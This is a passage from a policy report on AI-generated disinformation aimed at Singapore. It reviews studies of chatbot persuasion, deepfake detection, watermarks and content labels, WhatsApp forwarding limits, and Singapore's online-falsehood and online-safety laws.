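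It is unclear whether the campaign damaged relations. News reports said that Indonesia had begun cutting natural gas exports to Singapore on 24 October, while the posts were circulating, but nothing published connects the cuts to the posts. Even if anger at Singapore influenced the decision, the anonymous accounts may have added little, because a former minister had made the main accusation publicly.

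Dino warned that this kind of disinformation could intimidate people who speak out. In a May 2026 report, Amnesty International accused Indonesia's military of branding activists and journalists "foreign agents", and described people avoiding protests and keeping criticism to themselves. Nobody has tied the military to the October posts. A smear of this kind can intimidate even people who know it is false, because they can see what might happen to them. Yang Hui's argument depends on somebody believing the falsehood, so it misses this kind of harm.

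### Whether anyone changes their mind

The main doubt is that false content can reach many people without persuading them. Even its reach is uncertain. The Mandarin YouTube videos about Singapore's leaders drew millions of views, but experts suggested that bots could account for the traffic, according to the South China Morning Post.

Malicious deepfakes did not surge during Singapore's general election of May 2025. A law passed the year before had banned deepfakes of candidates during the campaign, so the election does not show what effect they would have had. Cruder fakery was common. In a sample of 16,811 comments, CNA judged 7,917, or 47 per cent, to be inauthentic. Under one video, 39 fake accounts posted 66 partisan comments in ten minutes. These figures show the scale of the effort but not whether it influenced any voters.

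Experiments can measure belief more directly, and recent ones found that AI can persuade people. About two months before the 2024 US election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues asked about 2,300 Americans to talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They report in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025) that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, voters on the opposing side moved by about ten points.

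Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a larger test for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the arguments to each person made much less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

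Neither experiment was much like scrolling through TikTok. The participants had agreed to take part and exchanged several messages with a chatbot, whereas someone who comes across a fake newsreader can scroll on after two seconds. The researchers also asked about candidates and policies, not about trust in people of another race. The results make it likely that AI can change minds in a conversation, but the campaigns against Singapore consisted of videos and posts.

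An older experiment is closer to Yang Hui's concern. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed a deepfake of Barack Obama to 2,005 people in Britain. It was more likely to leave them uncertain than to deceive them, and the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. This suggests how trust could fall without anyone believing anything false, though trust in news differs from trust in one's neighbours.

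It also supports the best reply to the sceptics, which is that a slow loss of trust would not show up in election results. A Chinese Singaporean who has grown a little more suspicious of Indians may vote as before but hesitate to rent them a room. But people can also use this reply to excuse any lack of evidence, because nobody can distinguish a fall in trust that is too slow to measure from no change.

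Researchers could measure it, though, by asking the same people every year, in all four official languages, how much they trust other races and the government, and recording what they watch. If Ang is right, trust should fall fastest among people who watch a lot of political video in Mandarin and rarely see news in English. If it fell equally among everyone, a dispute about jobs or housing would be a likelier cause. People who already dislike Indians may seek out such videos, so researchers would also need an experiment that randomly assigns who sees them and follows up some months later. YouTube and TikTok could disclose now how many of the views came from Singapore.

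## Detection, platform duties, law and public resilience

Governments have had to respond to falsehoods without good measurements of the harm they cause. Nearly all the advice to Singapore's Parliament at the end of Yang Hui's 2018 submission is about persuasion and cooperation, but Singapore has since relied much more on law.

### The 2018 recommendations

Indonesia's government had relied heavily on enforcement. In January 2018 it set up a national cyber agency that reported directly to the president, and its police had a special branch to find people who created hoaxes. Yang Hui describes these measures but does not recommend that Singapore copy them. The advice for Singapore draws mostly on what Indonesian clerics and volunteers had done.

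Yang Hui wanted administrators of private chat groups to warn members about false content and encourage them to check messages before sharing. She also wanted any member who noticed a hoax to feel able to tell the others. None of the Indonesian measures in the submission operated inside chat groups. The closest was the National Literacy Movement, an education ministry programme launched in October 2017 that included teaching people to be civil online.

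Yang Hui suggested that Singapore's religious and cultural leaders explain the problem in terms their own followers would recognise, as Pope Francis had done for Catholics. There was a precedent in Indonesia, where the country's top clerical body, the Indonesian Ulama Council, issued a fatwa against spreading hoaxes in 2017. The submission gives no evidence that the fatwa reduced hoaxes. About eight months after it was issued, police uncovered the Muslim Cyber Army, whose members believed they were defending Islam.

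Yang Hui also thought Singapore could work with technology companies through a neutral group modelled on Mafindo, an Indonesian volunteer organisation that debunks hoaxes with the help of platforms, ministries and the press. Compelling the companies by law might backfire, because deleting a post can draw attention to it (the "Streisand effect"). In China, heavy censorship had convinced some internet users that deleted posts were true.

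The last proposal was for ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, to publish a regular digest of disinformation in its members' languages, using work by groups such as Mafindo. The European Union's task force on Russian disinformation already published one every week. ASEAN's information ministers adopted a guideline on fake news in 2023, but it is advice to governments, not a digest. A digest might have been useful in October 2026, when Indonesian posts described a meeting at Singapore's embassy that never took place.

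A week after Yang Hui made the submission, RSIS published *Countering Fake News* (Haciyakupoglu, Yang Hui and colleagues, 2018), a survey of measures around the world. The survey gives law a larger role than the submission does, and it includes a Singaporean case that the submission lacks. In 2016 a court convicted a couple for running The Real Singapore, a website that earned advertising revenue from xenophobic falsehoods. The survey also lists, as one amplifier of fake news, AI agents that automate the work of the people who spread it.

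RSIS's summary of the survey concludes that it was too early to judge the new laws and that governments should combine them with other measures. Before an election, governments should work with companies and civic groups. When a falsehood spreads, they need fact-checkers and a crisis communication plan. Over the longer term, they should teach media literacy, encourage responsible sharing and define what technology companies must do.

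Singapore's parliamentary committee made 22 recommendations, including new laws, a fact-checking body and a national framework for public education, according to The Global Legal Post.

### Detecting what AI has made

A classifier is a model trained on examples of real and fake media to score how likely a new file is to be fake. Someone has to choose the score at which to act. Suppose a platform receives a million videos, of which 10,000 are fake, and its classifier catches 90 per cent of the fakes but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine videos. The classifier will flag 9,000 fakes and 49,500 genuine videos, so about 85 per cent of its flags will be mistakes.

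Deepfake detectors often do badly on material unlike what they were trained on. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested them on media that circulated in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Leading open-source detectors scored 50 per cent lower on video, 48 per cent lower on audio and 45 per cent lower on images than they had on older tests. The score is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen genuine file. Guessing scores 0.5, so a nearly perfect detector that loses half its score is no better than guessing. Commercial detectors did better but were less accurate than human forensic analysts.

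A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generative model adds to its output. An image model can slightly alter pixels, and a language model can slightly favour certain words, so that software with the right key can recognise the result. Heavy editing or rewording can remove the pattern, and people can avoid it by running a model that adds no watermark.

Yang Hui thought the law might one day have to require provenance records. These are signed histories that a camera or editing program attaches to a file, and software can check whether anyone has altered them. Indonesia's Press Council had tried something similar for publishers, awarding barcodes to reliable news sites. By February 2018 it had verified 250 sites, while more than 40,000 unregistered websites claimed to publish news.

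Provenance records on individual files also don't reliably reach viewers. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with a provenance record to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. Viewers can therefore infer very little from a missing record.

These methods are also less useful against cheapfakes. The footage of crowds in Little India was real, so a classifier would probably not have flagged it. A provenance record might have shown that someone filmed it on a weekend, when migrant workers have their day off, but not that the caption was misleading. Partnership on AI's *It matters how platforms label manipulated media* describes old images in a new context as a "far more common" problem than deepfakes.

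Checking such an image usually means searching for earlier copies and reading reliable news sources. The Straits Times' *Fakes are good business, don’t expect AI to stop generating them* (2026) calls making a fake "child's play" and checking one far more laborious. The difference in effort will probably grow as generators improve, because a fact-checker still has to find out what happened.

### Whether labels help

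A platform that identifies a fake can remove or label it. Twitter first applied its "manipulated media" tag on 8 March 2020, to a trimmed video of Joe Biden. In *Tagging Manipulated Media in a Polarized World* (International Policy Digest, 2020), Yang Hui called the tag a step forward but doubted that it would work. The tag appeared in a user's timeline but not when the user opened the tweet. Facebook did not tag the same video, and people who received it on WhatsApp would see no warning.

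Yang Hui's deeper objection was that a red flag tends to reinforce what people already believe. She based this on the political scientist Markus Prior's argument that people's existing preferences predict which content they choose. But that argument is about how people choose media, and does not show how they react to a warning. Facebook had also replaced its "Disputed" tag with more context about contentious articles.

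Warnings did better in experiments that tested them directly. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed headlines to 5,271 Americans. Warnings modestly reduced belief in false headlines, particularly those that suited the reader's politics. Yang Hui's argument implies that warnings on such headlines should backfire. *This photograph has been altered*, a research note on an experiment with 2,440 people, also found that labels on doctored photographs were effective.

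Pennycook and colleagues found that false headlines without a warning seemed more accurate when other headlines had one, probably because readers assumed that someone had checked the unmarked ones. In a second experiment, marking some true headlines as verified removed this effect. Generative AI makes the problem more serious, because if a platform catches only half of a large number of fakes, its labels may make the other half more believable. Labels that say only "made with AI" may also lead readers to take an unlabelled cheapfake for an honest picture.

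### WhatsApp's limit and what platforms must do

WhatsApp cannot label messages based on their content because end-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipients read them. A Facebook spokesperson in Indonesia told The Jakarta Post (2018) that limiting forwarding was therefore "the only thing we can do". In January 2019 WhatsApp announced in Jakarta that users could forward a message to no more than five chats at a time.

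Yang Hui expected WhatsApp's five-chat forwarding limit to be "only minimally helpful" in that year's Indonesian election. A message forwarded to five groups of 256 people could still reach 1,280 recipients, and many Indonesians had more than one phone and WhatsApp account. The limit also would not stop groups such as the Muslim Cyber Army from using WhatsApp to organise. Yang Hui argued that how people respond to a hoax matters more than how many receive it. In 2017, mothers had forwarded rumours of child abductions without checking them, and mobs in parts of Indonesia lynched suspected kidnappers.

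Yang Hui was too pessimistic about circulation. Forwarding fell by 25 per cent after WhatsApp introduced its five-chat limit, according to the International Institute of Communications' *WhatsApp limits message forwarding*. In April 2020 WhatsApp set a limit of one chat at a time for messages that had already been forwarded many times, and Tariq (2020) reports that the spread of viral messages fell by 70 per cent. These figures include both true and false messages, and nobody outside the chats knows how many were hoaxes, so Yang Hui's point about how people respond still stands.

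Users can get around the limit by copying a text and pasting it as a new message, which has no forwarding history. Generative AI makes this easier because each reworded version of a rumour starts with a forwarding count of zero. WhatsApp has also raised the maximum group size to 1,024, so one forward can now reach almost as many people as five could in 2019.

Singapore's newer rules require platforms to act when someone complains. The government wanted these rules because the media regulator had found that social media companies did not act promptly on more than half of users' legitimate complaints, according to Connected to India's *Singapore moves to tighten online safety laws*. The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, which Parliament passed in November 2025, created an Online Safety Commission and gave victims new grounds to sue.

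According to *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (Ministry of Law, 2026), a victim of harassment or stalking must first complain to the platform, and can go to the commission if the platform does not respond adequately within 24 hours. Victims of doxxing (the publication of someone's personal details to harm them), intimate image abuse and image-based child abuse can go directly to the commission. The commissioner can order a poster, group administrator or platform to restrict content or an account, and disobeying an order is a crime.

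The Act also requires group administrators to take reasonable steps when a victim notifies them of harm in their group, whereas Yang Hui had wanted administrators to act out of a sense of responsibility. At first, the duty applied only to the same five harms, which do not include political or racial hoaxes. The government left the other eight of the Act's 13 categories for later, including incitement of enmity and "inauthentic material abuse", which covers deepfakes of a person.

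The Online Safety Commission received more than 500 reports in its first two months, most often about doxxing and harassment, and over 90 per cent of those it referred to platforms have been resolved (Sardar, 2026, *Online Safety Commission received over 500 reports in first two months*). That is encouraging for victims such as Renae Cheng, whose overseas harasser spent two years posting AI-generated videos of a stranger kissing and groping her (AsiaOne, 2026, *Online Safety Commission offers hope, but victims want process simplified*). But a system that relies on victims' complaints does little about a false story that harms a whole community without naming anyone.

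### What Singapore's laws allow

Ministers can use POFMA, the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019, against such stories if they contain a false statement of fact and the minister considers it in the public interest to act. The usual order is a correction direction, which leaves the post up but requires the person who posted it to add a notice with a link to the government's account of the facts. Ministers can also order a platform to show the correction to everyone who saw the post, or to block access to the post.

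The POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) counts 92 cases, with 146 correction directions to people or organisations and 39 to platforms for their users. Ministers had never used the Act to order a platform to disable a post, nor had they used its power to restrict accounts that post falsehoods through bots or coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Yet the power to restrict accounts seems well suited to networks such as the AI newsreaders on TikTok.

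One reason may be that another law serves the same purpose. The Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act of 2021 gives the government powers over content and accounts in hostile information campaigns from abroad. In July 2024 the government used the Act to order five platforms to block 95 accounts linked to Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese businessman.

The ban on election deepfakes is narrower. Parliament passed it in October 2024, and it applies from the day the government formally calls an election until polls close. It prohibits publishing online election advertising that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not, whether or not it was made with AI. It does not cover cartoons, obvious memes or private chats, including the family groups that worried Yang Hui.

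Malicious deepfakes did not surge at the 2025 election, but the ban may not be the reason. At a CENS conference that October, the communications researcher Carol Soon said that one in three survey respondents had regularly encountered AI-manipulated content before the vote. RSIS's *DRUMS 2025* (2026) lists Soon's three possible reasons why the figure was not higher. The law may have deterred people, campaigners may have held back anyway, or some fakes may have been too realistic for voters to notice, in which case the survey figure would be an underestimate.

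In June 2026 the police used the Online Criminal Harms Act of 2023 to block the 14 posts about Indian Singaporeans. The Act does not require a falsehood, which helps explain the choice, since comparing people to curry is an insult rather than a factual claim that a minister can correct. The Ministry of Home Affairs assessed the posts as a likely offence under section 298A of the Penal Code, which covers knowingly promoting ill will between racial groups. In March the police had issued five directions to Meta under the same Act over a video of a man stepping on a Quran.

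An order under Singapore's online harms legislation can cover content made abroad because it applies to the platform that shows the content in Singapore. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Enforcement of online harms legislation's orders on non-English overseas platforms* (2026) explains that the Act covers content in every language, including AI-generated content. The overseas platforms that received orders complied in June. A platform that refuses could be prosecuted or lose access to users in Singapore. Other copies and reworded versions of the content can still appear.

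### The objection to ministerial power

Critics of POFMA object most to letting a minister decide what is false. The statement may be about that minister's own department. In the law's first months, ministers issued correction directions to opposition politicians, including Brad Bowyer and the Singapore Democratic Party. Recipients must comply with a direction even while challenging it. On appeal, the High Court can overturn a direction if the statement was true or an opinion, but not on the ground that the direction was against the public interest. People who might be right may keep quiet rather than pay for a court case.

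The government replies that falsehoods spread faster than courts can work, and that the Act does not cover opinion, criticism, satire or parody. A correction also adds information while leaving the original post up, so readers can compare the two accounts. Ministers have relied on corrections, which partly supports this defence. Corrections also address some of Yang Hui's worry about the Streisand effect, because people can still read the post and don't have to wonder what it said.

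But the reply is less convincing when ministers are judging claims about themselves. An independent body could make the first decision within hours, so speed alone does not justify giving that decision to a minister. The reply also doesn't cover the June posts. The police blocked them, so readers in Singapore could not judge the government's description for themselves.

The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) makes the opposite criticism in a case study, arguing that the laws work mostly after the damage is done and that POFMA cannot be used against a harmful deepfake that makes no factual claim. It recommends rules for specific dangers, such as political impersonation and content that inflames communal tension, rather than for deepfake technology as a whole. Such rules would leave more room for satire than a general ban, though officials would still have to decide what counts as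 inflaming tension.

### What the public can do

Yang Hui preferred to change how people react to falsehoods. The 2020 article on tagging calls for visual literacy, the ability to understand and create images and video. Singapore's National Library Board teaches a similar skill through S.U.R.E. (Source, Understand, Research, Evaluate). *MDDI's Response to PQ on Threat Assessment* (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2026), a reply to Parliament, lists the government's laws and detection tools but calls its efforts "extensive but not enough" without vigilant citizens.

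Many Singaporeans overestimate how well they can spot a fake. In a survey that the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published in July 2025, nearly 80 per cent of respondents were confident that they could identify deepfakes, but only one in four could tell them from genuine videos in a test. Teaching people to look for stiff heads and bad lip movements will become less useful as deepfake tools improve. Checking who posted a video, and whether anyone reliable has reported the same event, should remain useful for longer.

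Short media literacy lessons can help, but not everywhere. In *A Digital Media Literacy Intervention*, Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) showed people Facebook's tips for spotting false news. The tips improved their ability to tell false headlines from mainstream ones by 26.5 per cent in the United States and by 17.5 per cent among well-educated Indians online. The Indian gain had disappeared some weeks later, and people sampled in a mostly rural area of northern India did not improve. Readers also became a little more suspicious of accurate news, which is a drawback when the aim is to preserve trust.

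Fact-checks have more consistent effects on people who see them. For *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking*, Porter and Wood (2021) ran experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. Fact-checks reduced false beliefs by an average of 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. However, Porter and Wood showed participants the fact-checks, and Singapore's language gap makes people who get their news in Mandarin less likely to see them.

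Yang Hui hoped that a relative in the same chat group could pass the correction on in the right language, but this may be socially difficult. At the CENS conference, the anthropologist Sahana Udupa described how members of trusted WhatsApp groups can feel obliged to affirm or share a false message, especially when a senior relative sent it. A public correction from a niece could embarrass an uncle into defending the hoax, so a private message might work better.

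Starting with the people who forward the most messages may also be more efficient. The National University of Singapore's *Tracking Private WhatsApp Discourse About COVID-19 in Singapore* (2023) describes a group of "chronic" users who each forwarded an average of 14 messages about the pandemic in a week. The researchers suggested that health agencies encourage these users to subscribe to reliable WhatsApp channels. They would then have accurate information to forward, and their relatives would get it from someone they trust.
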